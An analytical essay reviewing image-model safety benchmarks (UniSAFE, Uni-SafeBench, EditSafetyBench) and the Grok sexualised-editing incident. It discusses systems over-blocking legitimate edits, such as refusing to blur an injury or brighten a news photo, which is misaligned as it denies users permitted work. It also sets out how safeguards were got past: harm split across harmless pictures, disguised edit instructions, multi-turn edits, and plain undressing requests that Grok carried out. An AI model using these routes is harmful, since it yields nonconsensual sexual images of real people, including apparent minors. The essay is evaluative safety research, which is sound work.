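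The published scores also suggest that the services blocked fewer requests when the harmful meaning was spread over two pictures. Let $d$ be the share of requests that return a picture, $h$ the ASR and $h_3$ the share of results rated 3. Every returned picture adds 1 to the total risk rating, every harmful picture adds another 1, and the most serious ones add 1 more. The average risk rating (ARR) is therefore

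$$\text{ARR} = d + h + h_3.$$

Since $h_3$ lies between 0 and $h$,

$$\text{ARR} - 2h \;\le\; d \;\le\; \text{ARR} - h.$$

GPT-5's average rating was 0.78 on text prompts and 1.27 on combinations. The formula implies that GPT-5 returned a picture for at most 52 percent of the text prompts but at least 57 percent of the combinations. The same calculation with the individual judges' scores implies that Gemini's service blocked at least 19 percent of text prompts and at most about 15 percent of combinations.

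Fewer blocks could account for GPT-5's whole increase in attack success rate (ASR). At least 51 percent of the pictures it returned for text prompts were harmful, compared with between 38 and 61 percent for combinations of two pictures. The generator may therefore have been no more likely to draw something harmful from two pictures than from a prompt, and the filters may recognise a forbidden scene more easily when words describe it. The higher ASR is a real weakness for someone using the service either way, but it is nearly uninformative about whether trained-in safety transfers.

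### Harmless parts and a forbidden whole

UniSAFE's edits also disguise the harm more than its text prompts do. The text prompts state the target openly, while the edit instructions avoid any words that name the harm and come with pictures that look harmless, so the harm arises only when the model combines them. A higher attack success rate (ASR) on edits could therefore mean that safety learned from text doesn't work on pictures, or that it doesn't work on disguised requests of any kind.

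A fifth type of request could separate these explanations by describing the harmless parts in words and asking the model to combine them, without supplying a picture. In the example, it would describe an airliner at an airport in one sentence and ask for a seaside setting in the next. If that prompt succeeded as often as the edit, the disguise would explain the gap. If it succeeded only as often as the open prompt, the gap would be due to the picture. EditSafetyBench instead keeps the instruction fixed and changes the picture.

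The conversations test uploads even less directly, because the user never supplies a picture. The first turn is a text prompt, and each later turn edits the model's own previous output. Gemini's largest increase, 9.9 points, was on this task, which may mean that its safeguards check each turn separately and don't detect that the sequence is leading to a harmful image. Such a weakness in handling context could also appear in a text-only conversation.

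How Lee and colleagues made the input pictures also limits the benchmark. They generated the pictures with Gemini-2.5-flash-image, one of the systems under test, and discarded a request if that model refused to make its picture. Every input had therefore passed the safeguards around Gemini's image model, which may make Gemini's ASR on edits higher than it would be with other pictures. The uploads also contain little or nothing objectionable as a result, so the benchmark hardly tests the hardest case for erased models, in which the upload already shows the unwanted content and the model only has to leave it there.

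UniSAFE does measure harm that arises from combining harmless inputs, which single-input tests miss. A prompt filter would accept "add a seaside setting", and an upload filter would accept an airliner. Only a check that considers both together, or examines the finished picture, could catch the harmful result. This problem may grow as models get better at merging two pictures into a coherent forbidden scene.

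### When weak editing looks like safety

Editing skill probably explains much of the pattern in the open models. Lee and colleagues found no sign that any open model in their study refused requests or had a working safety filter. When one of these models failed to produce a harmful edit, it returned some other picture, so a harmless result may just be a failed edit.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can be lower on edits than on text prompts simply because the model is worse at editing. A model with no safety training that follows 80 percent of text prompts but only 60 percent of edit instructions would have an ASR 20 points lower on edits. Qwen-Image's ASR falls by 15.7 points on edits, to 79 percent of its level on text prompts. Weaker editing would explain that entire fall if the model carries out edits about four-fifths as reliably as text prompts.

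Errors also accumulate over several turns. OmniGen2's multi-turn ASR is 31 percent of its text-to-image ASR. If all three edits had to succeed, a 68 percent success rate for each would produce that figure, since $0.68^3 \approx 0.31$. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models do better on safety in the complex tasks because they often fail to understand the instructions.

To check this, researchers could write a harmless version of each request, such as an airliner in a meadow instead of on a beach, and count how often the model completes it. UniSAFE has no such harmless versions. It does include a "self-awareness score", intended to separate robust safety from failure to follow instructions, which measures how often a model and an outside judge agree on whether the model's output is unsafe. But a model that was unable to make an edit can still correctly classify the resulting picture as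 harmless, so the score doesn't resolve the problem.

Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable models are less safe. They report a correlation of 0.53 between ASR for image outputs and scores on GenEval, a test of how well models follow text prompts. The calculation covers only four models and appears to use ASR on text prompts alone. The correlation is −0.28 when calculated with the average ASR over all image tasks, which the paper lists next to the GenEval scores. The paper gives editing scores for only two of the four models, too few to test whether better editors produce more harmful edits.

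For Qwen-Image, Lee and colleagues used one set of weights to generate pictures and another, Qwen-Image-Edit, to edit them, so the fall is measured between two different models. Qwen-Image also had little text-side safety to transfer, since its ASR on open text requests was 73.1 percent.

Editing ability can also distort the commercial results. If Gemini completes fewer edits than text prompts, its 7.6-point increase understates how much weaker its safeguards are on edits. If it is better at edits, perhaps because the supplied picture already contains most of the scene, part of the increase comes from that ability rather than from weaker safeguards.

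### A second benchmark with different targets

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks, including 390 text-to-image prompts and 229 edits. The text prompts come from an existing dataset, T2ISafety. For the edits, language models drafted instructions and people rewrote them to sound natural. The requested pictures therefore differ between the two tasks, which makes the comparison weaker than in UniSAFE. However, the edit instructions seem more direct. One example in the paper is an instruction to make a person look injured.

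The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes pictures and text. It first summarises the harmful intent of a request, then evaluates the result with that summary and again without it. Peng and colleagues call these two evaluations contextual and intrinsic safety. On edits, the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 93.0 percent of the time with the summary, but only 79.9 percent with the picture alone. On text-to-image results, they matched about 92 to 93 percent of the time either way.

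Only Bagel, Tar-7B and Gemini-2.5-flash-image could perform all seven tasks. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o only on tasks with written answers, because its image interface was unavailable to them. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* reports that 22.1 percent of the pictures Bagel made from text prompts were unsafe in context, compared with 50.2 percent of its edits. Bagel, which also appears in UniSAFE, never refused a request in either task.

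| Benchmark | Text prompts | Edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSAFE | 66.8 | 55.0 | −11.8 |
| Uni-SafeBench | 22.1 | 50.2 | +28.1 |

*Percentage of Bagel's results judged harmful. For Uni-SafeBench, the judge had the summary of the request.*

The benchmarks disagree about whether Bagel is worse on text or on edits. They differ mostly on text prompts, where the rates differ by a factor of three, while the rates for edits are only about five points apart. The prompts are a more likely cause than the choice of judge, since even the most lenient of UniSAFE's judges found 55.4 percent of Bagel's text-to-image results harmful. UniSAFE's prompts describe a complete scene around one clearly objectionable element, while T2ISafety's may be milder, vaguer or harder for Bagel to draw. Bagel's increase from text to edits in Uni-SafeBench may therefore reflect a difference between the two sets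 of requests and have little to do with the image input.

The benchmarks also differ in the overall level of risk they report. By Peng and colleagues' published totals, at most about 30 percent of Gemini's results on the two image tasks combined were unsafe in context. For the same image model, UniSAFE reports 44.0 percent on text prompts and 51.6 percent on edits. Comparing one benchmark's text-to-image rate with another's editing rate would therefore be meaningless.

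For Tar-7B, the totals imply a combined rate of about 17 percent on the two image tasks, roughly half of Bagel's. Tar-7B's rate may be lower partly because it is worse at editing. Peng and colleagues also tested the models on KRIS-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary edits, to avoid overrating models that refuse indiscriminately. KRIS-Bench scores can also help identify models that edit poorly, but they don't show whether a model could have completed the requests in the two image tasks.

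Bagel's edits also show why a harmful change can be hard to catch afterward. The judge rated 50.2 percent of them unsafe when it had the summary of the request, but only 27.1 percent when it had the finished picture alone. Together with the share that passed both checks, these figures show that about 28 percent of all the edits were unsafe only in context. An output filter that checks only the final picture would face the same difficulty. The rates depend on the judge, however. When Peng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a much larger model as the judge, the share of edits rated unsafe in context rose from 36.0 to 42.3 percent across the models tested.

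### Refusals that weaken before any picture arrives

Uni-SafeBench also uses questions about images to test whether harmful text or harmful pictures are more likely to trigger a safe answer. Peng and colleagues report that most unified models answer more safely when both the picture and the question are harmful than when only the picture is. JanusFlow, for example, answered safely 50.5 percent of the time when both were harmful and 19.3 percent of the time when only the picture was. They infer that harmful text activates what remains of the models' safety training more effectively than harmful pictures do.

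The table supports this for six of the 11 unified models. Four show the opposite pattern, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and one shows no difference. The two kinds of question also come from different datasets, so their difficulty may differ. Some open models seem to depend heavily on harmful wording, but this isn't a general property of unified models. The models also answered in text, not pictures.

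Another experiment in the benchmark suggests that these models may have lost much of their safety on text requests. Bagel and Tar-7B both build on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that gave safe responses to 98.1 percent of the benchmark's harmful text requests. Tar-7B did so for 66.0 percent and Bagel for 51.4 percent. Peng and colleagues then measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a word typical of a refusal. The probability was 0.942 for the original language model, 0.173 for Tar-7B and less than 0.00002 for Bagel.

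The models in this experiment received no pictures, so the loss of safety can't come from a failure to recognise harmful images. Training a language model to handle and generate pictures apparently weakened the refusals it had learned from text. Peng and colleagues don't isolate which part of that training was responsible. The damage isn't inevitable, since Show-o2, built on the same language model, still responded safely 89.4 percent of the time. But a high rate of harmful edits by Bagel is poor evidence that text-side safety fails to transfer to pictures, because Bagel had already lost much of that safety on text.

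## Benchmarks that pair the same instruction with safe and unsafe images

UniSAFE's text prompts and edits differ in wording as well as in form, so either can cause a gap between their results. EditSafetyBench changes only the picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, gave four image-editing systems the same nine instructions for pictures labelled safe and pictures labelled unsafe, and recorded which edits each system carried out.

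If airliners were the forbidden subject, one such test would give the instruction "brighten this photo" with a picture of an airliner and again with a picture of an empty runway. A service that checks only the instruction would treat both requests the same way, so if a service consistently refuses one more often than the other, the picture must be causing the difference.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) used a similar design for chat models, with 1,960 question-picture pairs, half of which show an unsafe situation. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) explains the reason for such pairs. If the text already reveals what is risky in the picture, a model can reach the right verdict without using the picture.

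Every request in EditSafetyBench includes an upload, so differences in refusals can't come from whether an image is attached. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching even a blank picture made chat models refuse more prompts that sound harmful but aren't, though not more plainly neutral ones. A similar effect could influence comparisons between text-only prompts and requests with uploads, like UniSAFE's.

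### The pictures and the instructions

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected the *UnsafeBench* pictures by searching a web image dataset and a gallery of AI-generated art for words associated with unsafe content. Two of the researchers labelled each picture, and a third joined in when they disagreed. Yang and colleagues took 660 of these pictures, half of them AI-generated, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures for each of 11 risk categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, political content and spam.

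Three of the nine instructions are neutral and ask the system to improve the picture's quality, adjust its brightness and contrast, or crop it. Three aim to reduce risk, for example by blurring private or sensitive details. The other three are unsafe in intent and ask the system to add unsafe elements or make unsafe content more prominent or persuasive. Pairing each instruction with each of the 660 pictures gives 5,940 requests per system.

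The systems were Gemini-2.5-flash-image, which UniSAFE also tested; gpt-image-1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT Image; and Alibaba's Qwen image editor, both as a hosted service and as open weights the researchers ran themselves. A request counts as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error.

### Subtracting the ordinary refusals

Gemini blocked 87.1 percent of the unsafe instructions but only 24.2 percent of the neutral edits to unsafe pictures. GPT Image's rates were 81.6 and 22.4 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that these systems respond mainly to text.

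Even the lower rates overstate how often the systems detected unsafe content in the pictures, because both systems also block some neutral edits to safe pictures. Gemini blocked 10.6 percent of those edits, so the picture's unsafe content accounts for 24.2 − 10.6 = 13.6 points. GPT Image blocked 6.8 percent, so unsafe content accounts for 22.4 − 6.8 = 15.6 points.

| Instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Hosted Qwen |
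|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6 → 24.2 (+13.6) | 6.8 → 22.4 (+15.6) | 1.5 → 12.0 (+10.5) |
| Risk-reducing | 11.2 → 20.2 (+9.0) | 7.2 → 20.5 (+13.3) | 1.5 → 11.0 (+9.5) |
| Unsafe in intent | 86.9 → 87.3 (+0.4) | 81.5 → 81.7 (+0.2) | 2.1 → 12.3 (+10.2) |

*Percentage of requests blocked on safe pictures → on unsafe pictures, with the difference in points. The local Qwen model blocked nothing. Calculated from the allow rates in Yang and colleagues.*

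These differences are too large to be due to chance. Each percentage is based on 330 pictures, each with three instructions. Even if a system always responded the same way to all three instructions, leaving only 330 independent results, the standard error of the difference for neutral edits would be just under 3 points for Gemini and GPT Image.

With the same correction, changing the instruction from neutral to unsafe on safe pictures raised Gemini's block rate by 76.3 points and GPT Image's by 74.7. The wording had about five times as much effect as the picture, a wider gap than in the headline rates. But the two changes don't pose equal risks, because an unsafe instruction asks the system to make something worse, while a neutral edit leaves an unsafe picture roughly as it was.

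The safe pictures are also an unusual baseline, because Qu and colleagues found them by searching for unsafe content. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 everyday photographs from the image-editing dataset MagicBrush. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to these photographs, and GPT Image blocked 0.7 percent. Yang and colleagues compare these rates with 14.0 and 11.5 percent on the main benchmark, but those figures include risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures. The rates for safe pictures alone are 10.9 and 7.0 percent.

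Both systems therefore seem to react to a picture's subject even when people judged the picture harmless. Compared with an everyday photograph, the total effect of an unsafe picture on neutral edits is about 21 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT Image, and roughly a third of that comes from subject matter alone. "Vision-blind" is too strong a description, but a service that allows three-quarters of neutral edits to unsafe pictures clearly doesn't rely much on the picture.

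### When the instruction is already unsafe

Gemini and GPT Image blocked unsafe instructions at almost the same rate whether the picture was safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the text overrides the visual risk. However, both systems blocked more than four-fifths of the unsafe instructions paired with safe pictures, so unsafe pictures could not have raised the rate much.

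Few unsafe instructions got through even with a safe picture, so an unsafe picture had little room to lower their allow rate. For neutral edits, an unsafe picture reduced Gemini's allow rate from 89.4 to 75.8 percent, a relative drop of about 15 percent. The same relative drop for unsafe instructions would have reduced their allow rate from 13.1 to 11.1 percent, a gap of 2 points, but the measured gap was 0.4. For GPT Image, the expected gap is about 3 points and the measured gap was 0.2. The standard errors are at least 1.5 points, so the benchmark can't reliably show whether unsafe text overrides the picture check or the check works as usual on the few requests left.

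The results on everyday photographs are evidence against a simple override in GPT Image. It blocked 68.5 percent of unsafe instructions there, 13 percentage points less than on the benchmark's safe pictures. The instructions were identical, so something about the benchmark's pictures made it more cautious. Gemini showed no such drop.

Yang and colleagues also suspect that GPT Image reacts to particular words, because it blocked one unsafe instruction every time and another only about two-thirds of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both texts the same score. But a system that responded to the meaning of the instructions could also reasonably treat them differently. An instruction to add something unsafe makes sense for any picture, while an instruction to emphasise unsafe content makes sense only for a picture that already contains some.

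### Blocking requests that would reduce harm

A service that evaluates the instruction and the picture together should block requests to blur an unsafe picture less often than requests to sharpen it. On unsafe pictures, Gemini and GPT Image each blocked about a fifth of risk-reducing edits, such as blurring. Those rates were only slightly lower than for neutral edits, by 4.0 points for Gemini and 1.9 for GPT Image.

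A service may refuse to hide an injury in a photograph that someone wants to share, for the same reason it refuses to make the injury look worse. An upload filter that runs before the service considers the instruction would produce this result. To do better, the system would need to consider the purpose of the edit as well as the content of the picture.

The risk-reducing instructions mention sensitive or harmful content, but on safe pictures that wording raised the block rate by less than one percentage point for either system. This is further evidence that neither system blocks a request just because it contains an alarming word.

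### Sexual content and the other ten categories

For sexual content, the three hosted systems blocked far more requests with unsafe pictures than with safe ones. In most other categories, the difference was small, or the systems blocked more requests with safe pictures.

| | Gemini | GPT Image | Hosted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 categories | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Sexual content | 40.7 | 45.6 | 57.8 |
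| Average of the other ten | 4.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

*Points by which the block rate on unsafe pictures exceeded the rate on safe ones, with all nine instructions combined. The last row is calculated from the figures in Yang and colleagues.*

Sexual content makes up one-eleventh of the pictures but contributes about half of the overall gap. Combining all nine instructions also makes the effect look smaller. If unsafe instructions showed almost no gap for sexual pictures, as they did across all pictures, the gap for sexual pictures under the other six instructions would be about 61 points for Gemini and 68 for GPT Image.

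For hate, GPT Image allowed 65.9 percent of requests with safe pictures and 68.1 percent of those with unsafe ones. The difference is within chance, as each rate is based on 270 requests. Both rates are close to the 66.7 percent that a system would allow if it ignored the picture, blocking the three unsafe instructions and allowing the other six.

GPT Image allowed 70.4 percent of the requests with unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8 percent. The researchers also surveyed company policies and found that OpenAI prohibits this kind of content and Google doesn't address it, so published rules are a poor guide to what these services block.

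Yang and colleagues attribute the exception to the long development of filters for sexual images. Qu and colleagues' tests of eight image classifiers provide some support. They used the F1 score, which combines how many unsafe pictures a classifier catches with how often its alarms are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. However, the editing systems reacted less strongly to shocking pictures than to sexual ones, even though the two were about equally easy to detect, so the companies' choices about what to block probably matter too.

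Yang and colleagues' selection of pictures may have enlarged the exception. Within each category, they chose the unsafe pictures that scored highest on OpenAI's moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), that model checks pictures for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate, harassment and illicit activity. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide states that the model returns a score of 0 in the text-only categories for a picture without text.

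The selected sexual pictures were therefore the ones an automated filter rated most obviously sexual. A hateful picture could rank highly only if it also looked violent, sexual or related to self-harm, so the hate category may contain subtler examples. Human reviewers had labelled all of these pictures unsafe, but they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The comparison between categories would be fairer if people rated how obvious the unsafe content is in each picture.

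Yang and colleagues use the same moderation model to argue that the generators' responses don't match the risk. It gave unsafe pictures with neutral instructions an average score of 0.195, compared with 0.113 for safe pictures with unsafe instructions, while Gemini and GPT Image blocked the second group far more often. But the researchers had picked the unsafe images for their high scores on this model, so the first group was bound to have a high average.

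### Hosted and local versions of one editor

The local version of Qwen carried out all 5,940 requests, while the hosted service, which uses the same underlying model, blocked 6.8 percent. Those blocks, which appeared as persistent errors with no explanation, almost certainly come from the service around the model.

Hosted Qwen seems to filter pictures rather than text, although Yang and colleagues, who tested it, suggest that it applies basic text filtering. On unsafe pictures, the service blocked 11.0 to 12.3 percent of requests whether the instruction was neutral, risk-reducing or unsafe. On safe pictures, it blocked 1.5 to 2.1 percent. For unsafe sexual pictures, the rate was 61.9 percent.

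The filter may inspect the upload, the finished picture or both. Neutral edits can't show which, because they leave the two pictures much alike. If the filter inspects finished pictures, its 2.1 percent block rate for unsafe instructions on safe pictures means either that few of those edits produced anything unsafe or that the filter missed the ones that did.

So a service can refuse unsafe uploads even if the model itself refuses nothing. Outsiders can't compare service and model in this way for Gemini or GPT Image, because neither has a public version that can be run locally.

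Qwen's editor, the local model, always returned a picture, but it may still have learned some safety, because a model trained to leave out a concept would also return a picture. Researchers would have to examine the edited images to detect that kind of safety.

### Should a service refuse to brighten an unsafe picture?

Yang and colleagues count a blocked neutral edit to an unsafe picture as a success, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. A news editor might want to brighten a photograph of a bombed street. The edit would add no violence beyond what the photograph already shows, and refusing it would hinder legitimate reporting. But someone could also use the same edit to make a degrading sexual picture clearer before passing it on.

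According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's general rules let a model transform certain restricted material that a user supplies, such as sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. These rules aren't specific to pictures and don't settle the case of the news photograph, but under them, the fact that a user already has the material can justify transforming one type of content and not another.

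The benchmark's categories make the problem harder because they come from a 2022 OpenAI content policy whose examples of restricted subjects include politicians, protests and people with illnesses. A service that blocked every neutral edit to an "unsafe" picture would score perfectly on this measure, but it might refuse to crop a photograph of a protest. The 13.6 and 15.6 points are good measures of how sensitive the systems are to pictures, but they don't measure how many of the allowed edits were mistakes. The case for refusal is much stronger for sexual pictures of people who did not consent than for pictures involving politics or health.

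### Decisions, outcomes and newer models

EditSafetyBench records whether a system returned a picture, without evaluating what the picture shows. It therefore counts a request as allowed even if the system responds to an unsafe instruction with a harmless edit. ChatGPT Images 2.5 responded this way to some sexual-content prompts. UniSAFE avoids this problem by evaluating the output.

The study also has no text-to-image requests for the same content, so it measures only whether a service reacts to a picture, not whether safety learned from text prompts transfers to uploads. A service might block an upload showing an airliner because its developer trained a separate airplane detector, rather than because of its training on text prompts.

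Yang and colleagues sent each request once, repeating only those that failed for technical reasons. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent identical image-transformation requests five times and found that GPT sometimes complied and sometimes refused, while Gemini was more consistent. This variation largely averages out over hundreds of requests, but a single refusal is weak evidence that a service will always block a particular edit.

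All nine instructions state the user's aim in words. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that safeguards were weaker when the picture itself conveys the request.

The tested models have successors. Google released Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 and version 2.1 that October, according to its release notes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists December 1, 2026, as the shutdown date for gpt-image-1-mini. Refusal rates can differ sharply among the newer models. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests for stereotypes using only text prompts, reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. The predecessors of these two models had blocked neutral edits to unsafe pictures at nearly the same rate as each other.

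## The Grok image-editing failures and other cases in released products

The benchmarks use requests that researchers wrote. In late December 2025 and January 2026, ordinary users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, on a much larger scale than in the benchmarks. Grok posted the results publicly on X. Some of the people appeared to be children.

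The Grok case would show that safety training on text prompts failed to transfer to image editing if Grok had refused to make the same pictures from text alone. The published accounts don't include that comparison, but they contain much evidence about how the safeguards failed.

### How editing came to X

The most detailed dates for Grok's image features come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. Grok gained image generation in August 2024, at first with another company's model and from December with xAI's own, Aurora. From March 2025, users could ask for a picture by mentioning the @Grok account in a post on X, and about a month later they could also ask it to edit pictures. In July, xAI replaced Aurora with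 Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited photograph.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* dates the sexual misuse of the @grok account to summer 2025. That August, xAI released a "spicy" option for turning generated pictures into videos. The Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition* (2025) quotes a now-deleted post in which an xAI employee wrote that this option could produce nudity.

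On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, a legal summary of the Canadian findings, says the misuse began shortly afterwards. But the button sent users to the separate Grok website. The best-known counts of sexualised pictures cover the public @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since about April. The weakness in that account therefore probably predates the button, though the button may have drawn attention to editing.

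### Statements and restrictions in January

The companies told the Canadian regulator that they began investigating on December 28. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked like minors.

The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* attributes a January 2 admission of "lapses in safeguards" to xAI, but according to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, the chatbot wrote it in reply to users. That makes it weak evidence of what the company had found, since a chatbot can write a plausible apology without any information about its own safeguards. An xAI employee had written more vaguely on January 1 that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails.

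On January 3, Musk responded that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X's safety account added that the company removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. These measures apply after Grok has made a picture, so they don't change which edits it will carry out.

On January 9, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 14 post in which Musk said that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but none of real people.

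X announced a broader block at about the same time, with a stricter rule for edits than for newly generated pictures. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked, worldwide, edits showing real people in revealing clothing, but blocked new pictures of that kind only where they are illegal.

### Reports that the restrictions were incomplete

After X restricted the feature, the standalone Grok app reportedly still made such edits, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI Forensics writes that Grok could still produce sexualised pictures of individuals on January 20. In early February, Reuters found that Grok did so even when users said the person had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

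In June, the Canadian regulator acknowledged that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. This is weaker evidence against the safeguards than newly generated images would be, because pictures made before a restriction can stay online long after the model has changed.

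SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. In an update that month, the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote that the company had restricted the standalone service in January to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The findings of January 20 and early February suggest that these restrictions failed to block some pictures or did not apply everywhere.

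### What the AI Forensics sample can estimate

The AI Forensics study *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected about 20,000 pictures that the @Grok account generated for 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite labelled 53 percent of all the pictures, and 55 percent of those that showed a person, as containing minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear. (The CNN report applies the 53 percent to pictures of people.) Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and got similar proportions, although a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

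About 400 of the pictures, or 2 percent, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexualised, but Bouchaud found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. Each of those 30 is a serious failure, though together they make up 0.15 percent of the sample.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as image requests, and many of the others were questions for Grok. AI Forensics' later brief incorrectly describes all 50,000 as image requests.

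The sample gives a reasonable estimate of how common minimal attire was among the pictures that @Grok posted publicly that week. Bouchaud applied no content filter, but he doesn't explain how he ended up with these 20,000 pictures rather than others. He collected the data on January 2, so the sample would lack pictures that X had already removed, though most of the material was still online.

The sample can't be used to estimate how often Grok complied, because it contains only finished pictures and leaves out every request that failed. It also doesn't cover private use of the app or show who had consented. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend may have begun with adult performers who requested pictures of themselves. The most important limitation for judging whether safety training transfers from text prompts to uploaded images is that the sample doesn't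 separate edited photographs from pictures that Grok generated from text.

AI Forensics sampled the account again on January 13 and 14 and found minimal attire in less than 10 percent of pictures, down from 53 percent in its earlier sample. The account's safeguards had probably improved, at least partly before X announced its new block. X had also restricted the feature to subscribers by then, which changed who was using it. Verified users had made 22 percent of the pictures before that restriction and made nearly all of them afterwards. This change in users could explain the whole drop only if verified users had a rate below 10 percent all along and everyone else had a rate of about 65 percent, which seems unlikely.

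### Where the figure of 6,700 an hour comes from

Many accounts of the case repeat that Grok produced 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour. The number comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose analysis was reported in a Bloomberg story that The Star reprinted as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Oh counted the sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures that @Grok posted during 24 hours on January 5 and 6. The other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new pictures an hour. The story doesn't describe how she identified the sexualised pictures.

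Some sources have changed the figure when repeating it. Common Sense Media describes it as a number of requests. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates it to late December and attributes the pictures to Aurora, which Grok Imagine had replaced the previous July.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, separately estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised pictures between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is roughly 11,400 an hour, 70 percent above Oh's rate. The Canadian regulator also cited a press estimate of 1.8 million for about the same period, but declined to endorse any of these totals.

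| Count | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Minimal attire in a sample of @Grok's pictures | 53 percent |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Estimated total of sexualised pictures | About 3 million |
| Oh | January 5 to 6 | Suggestive or nudifying pictures posted by @Grok | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | Minimal attire in a sample of @Grok's pictures | Below 10 percent |

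The counts are based on different definitions, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Oh classed 85 percent of Grok's pictures as sexualised, well above the share showing minimal attire in Bouchaud's count a week earlier. All the counts show a very large failure, but none includes a rate of failure per request.

### Did a photograph get past a refusal that text would have triggered?

The companies told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards with words that seemed innocuous. According to AI Forensics, plain requests worked, so users didn't need to get round anything. Bouchaud's examples include instructions that Grok carried out even though the words alone made their sexual purpose obvious.

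If AI Forensics is right, the case provides little evidence about whether safety trained on text prompts transfers to image inputs. The written request alone was enough to trigger a safeguard that responded to text, so that safeguard either failed to act or wasn't there. The Reuters test supports the same conclusion, since some of those users had told Grok in words that the person did not consent. Gemini and GPT Image, by contrast, blocked most of the openly unsafe instructions in EditSafetyBench.

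If users disguised their requests, as the companies say, the case would be more relevant, because the requests would resemble UniSAFE's disguised edits. But innocuous wording can also get past a weak filter when there is no photograph. Both versions may be true of different requests, for instance if plain wording was enough for swimwear but users disguised requests for nudity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to generate nude pictures but complied with requests to put people in photographs into revealing clothes.

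xAI's choice of what to forbid could explain that division without any difference between text and pictures. A picture of an imaginary adult in swimwear is harmless, so a developer has no reason to train a model against it. Putting the same clothing on a real person without their consent is abusive, and the photograph supplies the real person. Training a model to avoid a concept such as nudity doesn't cover this, however well the training transfers, because the harm depends on whom the picture shows.

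For most of the victims, there is no text-only request to compare, because a model can't draw a private individual from a name that wasn't in its training data. Only a photograph can supply that person's face. A model may be able to draw public figures from their names, so for them a request that gives the name could be compared with one that supplies a photograph. Public figures appeared in 6 percent of Bouchaud's sample.

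It is also unclear how strong Grok's safeguards were on text requests. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people and any sexualisation of children, but we can't tell from a policy what a company trained its model to do. xAI had been advertising sexual content since August. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports that a proposed class action in California alleges the spicy mode usually returned nudity even when the user had not asked for it. If that is true, a product setting produced the nudity, and users didn't need a written request or photograph to get past a refusal.

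Grok Imagine had some restrictions, and an anonymous source told CNN that Musk was "really unhappy" about them at a meeting in the weeks before the surge. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced around then that they were leaving, without giving reasons. Two of them had led work on post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. These events suggest that safety had little support within the company, but they don't show what the model had learned.

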